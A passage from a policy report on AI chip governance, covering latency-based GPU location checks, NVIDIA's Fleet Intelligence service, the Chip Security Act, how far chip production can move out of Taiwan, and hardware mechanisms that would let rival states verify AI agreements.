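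5 × 200 = 1,000 km

there and back, so the GPU is at most 500 km away. Each millisecond of the round trip therefore allows for 100 km of distance.

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take indirect routes, network equipment holds messages briefly and the GPU needs time to sign. If these delays used up 3 of the 5 milliseconds, the GPU would be within 200 km, but the test would still only show that it was within 500 km. Delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so an owner who adds delay on purpose can hide a chip's location but can't make a distant chip seem close. Forwarding the random number to a GPU in China, as TEE.fail did with a GPU in another computer, wouldn't help either, because the extra journey would add to the measured time.

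This guarantee holds only if the server assumes the fastest possible signal. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a cautious server would take a 5-millisecond reply to mean only that the chip is within 750 km. Estimates based on typical internet delays are more precise but easier to fool. If a 5-millisecond reply normally comes from about 250 km away, a smuggler with a private, direct fibre line could reply just as quickly from almost 500 km away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that unused fibre and fast connections could make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

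### Servers near borders

Export officials mostly need to know whether a chip has entered a banned country, which is often easy to establish. Singapore is a little under 2,000 km from Hainan, the closest part of China likely to have a large data centre. A GPU that replies to a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds can't be in Hainan, because even light in a vacuum couldn't make the round trip in that time. A data centre across the strait in Malaysia should be able to reply that quickly even on quite a slow connection.

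Northern Vietnam is much harder, because Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. Suppose a GPU is d km from the server, the border is D km from the server, and all the delays described above add t milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, the server can rule out China only if

d + 100t < D

Now suppose the GPU is b km from the border. Someone could travel from the server to the border by way of the GPU, so D can't be more than d + b. The condition therefore requires

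t < b ÷ 100

To rule out China as the location of a GPU in Hanoi, the extra delay has to stay below 1.4 milliseconds, wherever the server is. The best places for the server are beside the data centre or on the side of it away from the border. A server halfway between the data centre and the border could never rule out China, because it is equally close to both. Extra servers can cover other stretches of the border, but they can't raise the 1.4-millisecond limit.

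The time a GPU takes to sign counts towards this limit. In 1993, the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed having the device send very short replies during the timed part of the exchange and do the slow signing separately. A GPU would need firmware that supports this.

### Accuracy and cost

A rudimentary version of delay-based verification already works on NVIDIA's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. They cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. NVIDIA had shipped seven million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, so even the highest annual estimate is less than $2 per GPU. Cost is therefore a poor reason to reject the idea, though these estimates exclude the staff needed to investigate suspicious results.

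There is much less evidence about accuracy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). To guarantee that from a single server, the reply would have to arrive within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time for signing. A server close to every large data centre might make this possible, but nobody seems to have published a field test that achieved it. An NVIDIA official claimed less for the company's own software, comparing its precision to that of other internet-based location services, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report. That should usually be enough to identify the country.

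### What NVIDIA's software reports

NVIDIA confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software to check a chip's location and had been demonstrating it privately. An NVIDIA official said the software would time communication with servers run by NVIDIA and would come first to Blackwell chips, which have better attestation features than older ones. NVIDIA's *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* describes an optional service that customers install themselves and that can't change a GPU's settings.

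The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and is free. A small program on each server collects data such as power use, temperature, errors and firmware versions, and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service. The program's source code is public, so owners can see what it collects. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, NVIDIA also checks each GPU's attestation report daily or on request. It doesn't offer this check on Hopper, although that generation makes up more than half of the seven million GPUs. NVIDIA's release notes, *Fleet Intelligence*, show that the company later added support for some chips older than Hopper.

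It isn't clear how much the service proves about location. NVIDIA's description of the May release explains the attestation check in detail but doesn't mention timing. The setup instructions tell customers to give each machine a "compute zone", a label that groups machines at the same site, and NVIDIA displays whatever label the customer supplied. The release notes mention separate location fields without explaining where the data comes from. Customers can also request an inventory report digitally signed by NVIDIA, but the signature shows only that NVIDIA issued the report, so a location the customer typed in could still be false.

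The service began as a voluntary tool, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that smugglers could decline to install it. But in November 2026, Bloomberg reported that NVIDIA would require cloud companies in South-East Asia to enrol before becoming official partners, a status that gives them preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware added that NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), NVIDIA extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States without giving a start date or explaining how audits would check location.

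The about 100,000 GPUs enrolled so far are equal to less than 2 per cent of the seven million. They are also probably the least suspicious, since most of their owners volunteered.

### How an owner could evade the check

A thief who copied a GPU's secret key could use a small device in an approved data centre to sign replies while the GPU ran elsewhere. This seems difficult now, since the TEE.fail attack extracted a key from an Intel processor but not from a GPU. Someone who took over a landmark server could do more damage by faking the measurements for every chip it checked. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a dense network of servers near high-risk countries and a central register of where each chip should be. If several servers timed the same chip, a false result from one would be easier to spot.

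The simplest way to avoid the check is to disconnect the chip from the internet. Some honest owners also keep sensitive machines offline, and ordinary faults can stop replies, so a missing reply doesn't prove smuggling. Inspectors can still use missing replies to decide where to look. If 500 GPUs from one shipment stopped replying in the same week, the exporter would have good reason to send someone to inspect them.

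A chip also can't reply until someone installs it and connects it to a network. Smugglers can exploit this period, and a delay-based check couldn't have located the boxed computers that worried NVIDIA at Megaspeed. Exporters could require every chip to make contact within a certain time after delivery. That wouldn't stop someone from stealing a shipment, but it would limit how long a theft could go unnoticed.

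A correct location doesn't show who is using the chip. A GPU in Malaysia could pass a location check every day while a Chinese company rented it.

### Locating, limiting and disabling

Location reporting leaves the chip running whatever the result. Other proposals would let someone other than the owner control what the chip does.

| Function | Effect on the chip | If the owner disconnects it | If the system fails or someone steals its keys |
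|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | None | Reports stop, but the chip works | Outsiders may learn where chips are, or officials may believe false reports |
| Usage limit | Runs slowly or refuses some work | The limit can still apply | Permitted work may slow down, or banned work may go ahead |
| Expiring licence | Stops unless someone renews the licence | Works until the licence runs out | Honest owners may lose their chips, or a thief may renew licences for smuggled ones |
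| Remote disabling | Stops on command | Keeps working | A thief may stop many chips at once |

An expiring licence would be more effective against smugglers than a remote command, because they couldn't avoid it by disconnecting the chip. It would also be riskier for honest owners, because their chips would stop working if the licence wasn't renewed. Suppose each GPU needs a new licence every 90 days and the renewal dates are spread evenly. If the issuer went bankrupt or shut down its service, a data centre with 9,000 GPUs would have 100 stop working each day, and all of them would be disabled after 90 days.

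*Geofencing* would combine a location check with a usage limit, so that a chip stops working outside an approved area. If a slow network made an honest owner's GPU look too far away, a location report might lead to a phone call, but a geofence would shut the GPU down. Anyone who could slow the owner's internet connection could then disable the chip without stealing a key.

These other functions could use some parts of a location check. They all need a way to identify each chip, and most would benefit from regular contact with an outside server and a register of owners. But a location check lacks the essential part, the code or circuitry that restricts the chip when a condition isn't met. NVIDIA's monitoring program can't restrict a GPU, and the company's GPUs work without the program. NVIDIA could try to add restrictions through a firmware update, but it could do that even if it had never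 built a location check.

A location-checking program that runs on the server is easy for the owner to inspect but also easy to remove. Avellar and Grunewald describe a version in the chip's firmware, which would be harder for a smuggler to avoid but would put another piece of code beyond the owner's control. They propose giving this code only a limited connection to the rest of the chip. If it can sign a number and send it back but can't affect calculations, turning it into a kill switch would require a further firmware change. Independent experts could check that the code is limited in this way if NVIDIA published it.

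The step from locating chips to disabling them may be easier politically than technically. Once officials have a list of missing chips, they will probably ask why those chips still work. Foster's planned bill on operating licences already moves in that direction. But a location check that caught most smugglers would weaken the case for licences.

### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. The bill would have required chipmakers to build location technology into their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised version in March 2026.

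The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections. Delay-based checks are another option. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that certification by an American company in control of the chips could qualify too, which would help sites that keep their machines offline. The Commerce Department would choose among the options, so the act could become law without any chip having to report its location.

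Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, sensibly objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could move chips before or after the visit. Rehman also thinks the deadlines, several of which became longer between the two versions, are much too long.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
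| Require a security mechanism on exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Require reports when a mechanism can't rule out diversion | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assess further mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Require those mechanisms | Compulsory if judged appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The requirement applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A GPU already abroad would apparently need no mechanism as long as it stayed with the same owner, and a smuggler who moved one would be unlikely to add a mechanism. The act would therefore do little at first about the millions of chips already sold.

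The act's supporters say it forbids kill switches, but the clause they cite only stops officials from using the act to demand one. It wouldn't stop NVIDIA from adding a kill switch or Congress from requiring one in another law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the clause, apparently from an earlier version, under which nobody may read the act as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". CSIS says the later assessment would cover ways to throttle a chip. If the clause is in the final text and applies to those mechanisms, Commerce could study throttling but not require it.

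### Is it feasible?

Foster says NVIDIA privately called chip tracking feasible, despite its industry association's public doubts. According to Newsroom America, that goes further than anything the company has said in public. The account rests on the word of Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, but NVIDIA's own statements and actions support it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes NVIDIA calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and the company now requires some customers to use a tool that it says can verify location for government audits.

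The two sides may also mean different things by "feasible". Finding the country of a connected GPU is clearly possible if its owner cooperates. Nobody has shown that a delay-based check can reliably catch determined smugglers in dozens of countries, and trade associations wanted the check tested at global scale before Congress required it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the companies that want this evidence also oppose the deployment that would provide it. Starting with a few high-risk countries would avoid this problem and show how often honest owners fail the check, which matters as much as how many smugglers it catches. The committee's text seems to allow this, since Commerce has to require only feasible techniques.

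The act is much more likely to become law now that congressional leaders have agreed to add it to the annual defence bill. Eastland reported that it would direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests inspections are still an option. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had earlier passed their own versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress does not appear to have released or voted on the combined text by 5 December, so the act's final wording could still differ from the March version.

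A veto looks unlikely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*). The bill could still run into trouble over matters unrelated to chips, such as its provisions on military cooperation with Israel, which twelve senators want to remove (Yeni Şafak, *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*).

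## How long would it take to replace Taiwan's factories?

American factories could probably make and package a leading AI chip without help from Taiwan by about 2028, though only in small numbers and with imported memory. No company plans to replace Taiwan's whole output. TSMC intends to build 13 advanced plants in Taiwan over the next several years and only five or six abroad, according to 张's transcript of its October 2026 results call.

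The table lists the main projects outside Taiwan, with the dates their owners have given.

| Project | What it will make | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4-nanometre wafers | Running since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3-nanometre wafers | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Advanced packages | Early 2028 |
| GlobalFoundries, United States | Bases for CoWoS packages | First half of 2028 |
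| TSMC Japan, second fab | 3-nanometre wafers | 2028 |
| TSMC Arizona, first packaging plant | CoWoS packages | Before 2029 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2-nanometre wafers and a later version | By the end of the decade |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth fab | Not announced | No date |

### Wafers from Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix for a new factory in 2020, and its first fab there took more than four years to reach volume production. The fab can make dies for NVIDIA's Blackwell, which uses the same family of processes, but not for Rubin, which needs a 3-nanometre process.

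The second fab should fill that gap. In January 2026, TSMC moved the fab's start from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had asked it to hurry, according to Focus Taiwan. By October it was aiming for the third quarter of 2027. TSMC finished the building in 2025, so installing the machines and getting them to work reliably is taking about two years. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that customers also have to qualify their own designs on the new line. Even if NVIDIA does this quickly, few finished chips from the second fab are likely to reach customers before 2028.

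Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that machines would start arriving at the third fab in September 2027. The second fab was due to receive its first machines in late 2026. If the third fab takes as long as the second to get from first machines to production, it could start production in 2028, well before the official target.

Arizona will still be behind Taiwan, where TSMC began 2-nanometre volume production in late 2025. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C. C. Wei said the company gives its newest process priority for land in Taiwan because the factory has to work closely with the research staff.

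TSMC has pledged $265 billion for Arizona, enough for 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research centre. At a ceremony for the fifth fab on 4 December 2026, Trump put the total at $365 billion, but TSMC said its pledge had not changed. AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* calls even the lower figure aspirational, because TSMC has no timeline for spending it. Wei told analysts in July that the schedule would depend on the market. The pledge equals more than four years of TSMC's total capital spending at the 2026 rate, and most of that total has to go to plants outside Arizona.

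TSMC is also considering Texas and has sent teams to evaluate sites there. It has told officials that a property-tax reduction would help decide whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. In the separate talks about Terafab, Wei's condition is that TSMC run the factory, but Musk has said that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC would at most sublease part of it, as Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* reports. Neither project has a production date, so neither would help in a crisis this decade unless it moved unusually fast.

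### Why the wafers fly to Taiwan

AI dies made in Arizona have had to go to Taiwan for packaging because all of TSMC's packaging lines are there, according to TecnoAndroid. This was reasonable when Arizona had only one fab. Wafers are light and valuable, so flying them costs little compared with building a packaging line that one fab might not fill. The industry also paid little attention to packaging. "Packaging was always that thing that you just didn't worry about," Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, told reporters, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard.

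TSMC still had no packaging line in Arizona in early December 2026. It began early construction of its first packaging plant there that year, but according to GeekRadar, the company has not said which products the plant will handle or when. But Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, told Reuters in April that the company aimed to offer CoWoS packaging in Arizona before 2029. 聯合新聞網's *台積電高層：擬2029年前在亞利桑那州啟用晶片封裝廠*, a Taiwanese account of that interview, adds that many of the chips Apple and NVIDIA buy from Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging.

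Until more dies can be packaged outside Taiwan, the Arizona fab does little to protect the supply of AI chips. If Taiwan were blockaded, the fab would still produce good dies, but hardly anyone could turn them into working GPUs.

### How much CoWoS capacity is there?

Packaging is scarce even without a crisis. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said capacity was so tight "it limits my customers' growth". TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so analysts and newspapers estimate it, relying mostly on unnamed suppliers.

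| Estimate | Wafers a month, 2026 | Wafers a month, later |
|---|---|---|
| Industry estimates cited by TrendForce | Over 106,000 | 227,000 in 2027 |
| China Times | Over 130,000 | Over 200,000 in 2027 |
| Other Taiwanese press reports | 130,000 at the end of the year | 260,000 at the end of 2028 |

The first row comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, the second from Asianet Newsable and the third from TecnoAndroid.

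None of them explains the difference, but part of it may come from using different dates. If capacity grew steadily from 82,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026 to 130,000 at the end, the average for the year would be 106,000, and both figures would be right. Some estimates may also include work that TSMC passes to other packagers. The numbers for 2027 are plans, so they are less reliable than those for 2026.

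The number of wafers is also an imperfect measure of how many chips TSMC can package. Rubin's shared base is about a fifth larger than Blackwell's, so roughly a sixth fewer fit on each wafer. If every customer's base grew that much, doubling the number of wafers would increase the number of chips by only about two thirds.

### Packaging by other companies

CoWoS has two main stages. First, a packager attaches the dies and memory to the shared base, a wafer-sized *interposer*. Then the same company or another one cuts the wafer up and mounts each piece on a *substrate*, a larger board that connects the chip to the server.

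GlobalFoundries will make silicon interposers for TSMC in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract, with output growing from the first half of 2028. This will remove one reason to depend on Taiwan, but a packaging plant will still have to attach the dies to the interposers.

Amkor, an American packaging company, is working with Apple and NVIDIA on an Arizona plant. It expects to finish the building by mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, before TSMC's packaging plant opens. 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用* reports that Amkor and SPIL will build lines in Arizona for the second stage of CoWoS, so that TSMC can concentrate on the first. If Amkor's plant handles only the second stage for NVIDIA's chips, they can't be fully packaged in Arizona until TSMC's plant is ready.

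NVIDIA's reported funding for SPIL, a Taiwanese chip packager, would pay for factory space and equipment, but the Reuters report doesn't say where. Any lines SPIL adds in Taiwan would help with today's shortage but would be lost in a blockade, like those already there. The same is true of AMD's plan to invest more than $10 billion in Taiwan's chip industry. Powertech, another Taiwanese packager, plans a joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore, which would be safer from a blockade and could begin production in 2028.

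Intel has the most substantial alternative, a method called EMIB-T. It connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges set into the substrate, so it needs no full-sized interposer. TecnoAndroid reports that Taiwanese analysts estimate Intel's capacity will be equivalent to 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028. Wei says he welcomes the alternative, because customers who package their dies at Intel can buy more wafers from TSMC.

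But a designer has to plan for EMIB-T early on, since the connections on the dies must match the package. NVIDIA therefore couldn't simply send finished Blackwell dies to Intel if Taiwan's packaging lines closed. TecnoAndroid considers EMIB-T particularly suitable for custom chips such as Google's and Amazon's.

### Testing, boards, memory and servers

Testing is also becoming a bottleneck. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper, and that a Rubin could take up to seven times as long as a Hopper. Wei told analysts in July that test machines were in short supply. The main makers of these machines are in Japan and the United States, so testing could move more easily than wafer production, but delivery times for chipmaking equipment have reportedly stretched to as long as eight months.

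The supply of substrates depends less on Taiwan. Ibiden of Japan is one of the largest makers, and Ajinomoto, also Japanese, makes most of the insulating film used in substrates. Taiwan's Unimicron is another large supplier, so an outage in Taiwan would still cause a shortage, but other companies could fill part of it.

Trouble in Taiwan may also stop production of some of the newest HBM, even though most HBM comes from South Korea. TSMC lists the base dies of HBM stacks among the products that use its 3-nanometre process, and a stack can't work without its base die. Production of older types could continue.

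Server assembly is the easiest step to move, because workers are putting together finished parts and a new assembly line needs far less specialised equipment than a fab. The assemblers are mostly Taiwanese companies, but they already have large plants in Mexico, and in 2025 NVIDIA announced that Foxconn and Wistron would build its AI computers in Texas.

### Tariffs and the trade deal

The Trump administration has used tariffs to speed up this move. In January 2026, the United States and Taiwan agreed to a trade deal under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States. Another $250 billion is meant to bring over other parts of the supply chain, according to NIST (2026). The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents TSMC's July pledge as a result of the deal.

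In return, Taiwanese chipmakers get relief from US chip tariffs. Under the terms the Commerce Department described in January, a company building US fabs could import up to 2.5 times the capacity it was building without paying the special duties on chips. The limit would fall to 1.5 times once the fabs were finished.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC considers an additional USD100 billion investment into Arizona fabs* notes that the first $250 billion largely reflected plans companies had already announced. Trump credited his tariffs for TSMC's decision to build in Arizona. But The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom* points out that the company announced the site in 2020, and that Biden's CHIPS Act later supported it with up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. Demand for chips probably explains at least as much of the recent acceleration as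 the tariffs do.

Tariffs make packaging in Arizona more attractive, unless the chips are exempt. 聯合新聞網 reported in April that a chip sent to Taiwan for packaging would face a duty of at least 15 per cent on its return. The amount depends on the value customs officials use. At 15 per cent, the duty would be $960 on the $6,400 that a B200 costs to make, which is less than the $1,600 or so that American production might add. It would be $4,500 on a price of $30,000, which would easily justify packaging the chip in the United States.

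Building abroad also costs TSMC money, but not enough to stop the company from doing it. TSMC expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by nearly two percentage points in 2026, or about $3.5 billion, and by three or four points over the next few years. Tariffs can't shorten the wait much, because Arizona still needs packaging lines that won't exist until 2028 at the earliest.

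### A year without Taiwan

Suppose nothing could leave Taiwan during 2027, whether because of a blockade or for some other reason. The number of AI chips that other countries could finish each month would be

finished chips = the smallest of (chips' worth of dies, packaging, memory and assembly)

Memory and assembly are unlikely to limit production at first, so the calculation below covers only dies and packaging. It uses Blackwell because the first Arizona fab can't make Rubin. The result depends on several rough assumptions.

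- The fab produces 20,000 wafers a month, the capacity TSMC planned in 2020, and half of them are for AI chips. Apple and AMD also use this fab.
- Each wafer gives 40 usable dies, and each chip needs two. That makes 10,000 × 40 ÷ 2 = 200,000 chips a month.
- One packaging wafer has room for 16 chips.
- Packagers outside Taiwan, apart from Intel, can do the equivalent of either nothing or 5,000 CoWoS wafers a month. The second figure is a guess.
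- Intel can do 17,500, the middle of the estimate for 2027.

| Packaging available outside Taiwan | Dies for | Packaging for | Finished chips a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that suits existing designs | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 wafers a month | 200,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| The same, plus all of Intel's lines | 200,000 | 360,000 | 200,000 |

In the first two rows, packaging is the limit, so doubling the number of Arizona wafers wouldn't produce any more chips. In the third, packaging is plentiful and the fab becomes the limit. That case is very optimistic, because customers would already need to have designed chips for both Intel's packaging and the Arizona process.

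If TSMC would have packaged 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 without the outage, its normal output would be about 3.2 million chips of this size. Factories outside Taiwan could therefore replace at most about 6 per cent of that output, and possibly none. Samsung and Intel could keep making their own chips, but moving an NVIDIA design to either would take longer than the outage. Chinese production for Huawei would also continue, though few other countries could rely on it.

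Chips already in data centres would keep working, so existing AI services could continue. In the table's best row, the output would raise the world's AI computing power at the end of the year from roughly 40 per cent of its normal level to about 44 per cent. Companies would have to choose between running their current models for more customers and training new models.

The situation should be better in 2029, though by less than the investment figures suggest. Two Arizona fabs of the same size could supply dies for 400,000 chips a month. Packaging them would take 25,000 wafers a month, and neither TSMC nor Amkor has said how much its Arizona plant will handle. If the two plants could package that many, a year's output would equal about 11 million H100s, close to NVIDIA's annual shipping rate at the end of 2025. That would be a valuable reserve for hospitals, armed forces and the largest AI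 companies. But Taiwan might by then be packaging 260,000 wafers a month, so Arizona would still replace less than a tenth of the lost output.

Recovering from a permanent loss would take much longer. Wei says it takes more than five years to develop a process and product, prepare the capacity and reach high volume. Copying an existing process should be quicker, but the first Arizona fab took over four years even with help from Taiwan's engineers. Without them, and with every chipmaker ordering the same machines from ASML at once, replacing most of Taiwan's advanced output would probably take closer to ten years than five.

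### Does an American factory make chips harder to tamper with?

Moving production has a clearer benefit for the supply of chips than for their integrity. TSMC owns the Arizona fabs as well as those in Taiwan, and the Arizona fabs use processes developed in Taiwan. If someone altered NVIDIA's layout files before they reached the fab, the change would be reproduced in either place. A corrupted design tool would also have the same effect in both, and moving production wouldn't make NVIDIA's signing keys any safer.

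An American location helps against some attackers. A Chinese agent may find it harder to recruit or threaten a worker in Phoenix than one with family and business ties in China. US officials can also inspect the site and prosecute an offender without another government's help. This may be a real but modest advantage for the US government. Attackers can also bribe American employees, and the former TSMC engineers convicted of passing on secrets were helping a supplier rather than a foreign army.

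The United States has moved wafer production first, although Coleman's panel rated packaging and testing as much riskier stages. For now, a die made in Arizona for an American data centre crosses the Pacific twice and is handled more than if TSMC had made it in Taiwan. If the panel was right, the American packaging plants will do more to protect the chips' integrity than the fabs have, provided that Amkor and the others control access to their production lines well.

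A second fab could also help check the first, since inspectors looking for a Trojan often lack a chip they know to be clean. If TSMC made separate masks for Arizona and Taiwan, a customer could buy the same product from both and compare the circuits under a microscope. A difference might reveal that someone had tampered with one site's masks or wafers, though engineers would have to rule out innocent differences between the two production lines. The comparison would miss any change made to the shared layout, because both chips would contain it. But the customer wouldn't have to trust either factory, and the second one could just as well be in Japan.

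## Could rival states rely on the same chips?

Trust in a chip is hardest to establish when two rival governments both need to trust it. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size without first testing it for dangerous abilities. Each would want proof that the other was complying, and the most direct proof would be records from the chips that did the training. But each might suspect the other of designing, making or altering those chips to give false records.

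Some people in the industry want governments to prepare for such an agreement. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The company amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that these tools would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other.

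### Who would doubt which chips

Each country would have to inspect the other's data centres and allow inspections of its own. Each country's doubts would depend on who designed the chips and who holds them.

| Chips | Who has doubts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA chips in the United States | China | An American company designed them and signs their firmware, and Americans hold them |
| NVIDIA chips in China | United States | China could extract their keys or alter the hardware |
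| NVIDIA chips in China | China | The checks might also leak its secrets or let someone disable the chips |
| Huawei chips in China | United States | Chinese companies designed, made and hold them |

China would have the most trouble believing reports from American data centres. Washington could order NVIDIA to approve firmware that under-reports, and the chips would still pass attestation. Making the chips in Taiwan would hardly reassure Beijing, because Taiwan relies on American support and Chinese officials can't inspect TSMC's fabs.

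The United States would worry more about a rival government holding the chips, because that government could mount attacks like TEE.fail with far more money than the researchers had.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. The inspecting state must confirm that the other side's declared work happened as described, that the work obeyed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no large data centres are hidden. A cheating state has to defeat only one check, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

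### Security features in the AI chip

The best place to record what an AI chip computes is the chip itself. Secure boot could make the chip run software that logs its work, and attestation could sign the log. Confidential computing could let a foreign inspector test a model without seeing its weights. Much of this technology is already on sale, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software.

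Baker and colleagues found that such features have a mixed record, at best, of resisting attack. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities across its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. iPhones, however, have become much harder to break into. Publicly known methods once worked on many of them but now work only on phones with software several years out of date.

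According to the review, commercial incentives are to blame for much of this. Security can slow a chip down or delay its release, and chip companies rarely invite leading outside researchers to attack their products. Flaws in fixed circuits are also expensive to remove, since replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Better engineering would fix only part of the problem, because a rival state may not trust the engineers and can't fully inspect a finished chip without destroying it.

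*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the 2026 feasibility taxonomy, rates 20 possible mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspections are deployable now, but tamper-resistant counters that measure a chip's total computation and cryptographic proofs of how a company trained a model still need research. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least ready. These ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, so secret work may be further ahead.

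The taxonomy cites an estimate that new on-chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second, simpler processor. All data going in or out would pass through this *guarantee processor*. It could record how much computing went into a model, combine its records with those of other devices, and sign a statement that the total was below a limit without revealing the exact total to the rival state.

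If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip. This circuit would have no connection that let anyone trigger it remotely.

With this design, a state would have to trust the guarantee processor, the enclosure and the factories that made them, but not everything inside an NVIDIA GPU. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be public and every country involved to be able to monitor the supply chain to its own satisfaction.

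Some of the parts exist, including open root-of-trust designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. But according to the taxonomy, as of April 2026 nobody had built the complete device or tested it against physical attacks. It also isn't clear how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early ones to compromise on security.

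The device could also enforce rules, which is politically harder. In one version, the guarantee processor would block the AI chip unless it received a firmware update every few months. If each country could approve updates for its own chips, either could approve one that let it cheat. If both had to approve every update, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing. Petrie and colleagues suggest giving the decision to a larger group of states, but the United States and China would then have to accept being outvoted. A device that only reports would avoid this dispute, though governments would need another way to punish violations.

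### Simple devices outside the chip

A monitoring device doesn't have to be as advanced as the chip it monitors. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest that rival states could make such devices together in older factories and inspect them jointly. They think a focused effort might design, build and deploy these devices in as little as several months.

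Chips made with older technology are easier to inspect, as the 2023 imaging test showed. Each country could pick chips at random from a shared batch, take some apart to check them and install the rest.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It would work in four steps.

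1. The device calculates hashes of all the data entering and leaving the data centre.
2. It sends the inspecting state only the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data.
3. The inspecting state later chooses some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The operator sends that data to a secure facility, where computers confirm that it matches the hashes and repeat the declared work to see whether they get the same results.

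If one in 1,000 records were false, checking 3,200 at random would give about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, by the formula used earlier for sampling chips to open.

Neither country has to trust the other's processors in the device. Simple optical parts split the light in the cables, so each side gets its own copy of the signals and can check what the other's equipment is doing. Both sides also contribute to any random numbers the device uses, so neither can choose them alone.

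Cankaya and colleagues haven't yet built the device, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. For the device to work, guards or inspectors would have to make sure the data centre had no other outside connection. The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, so it wouldn't directly detect the work. An operator might also hide information in a model's ordinary answers. In the worst case the researchers considered, a large data centre could leak a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days.

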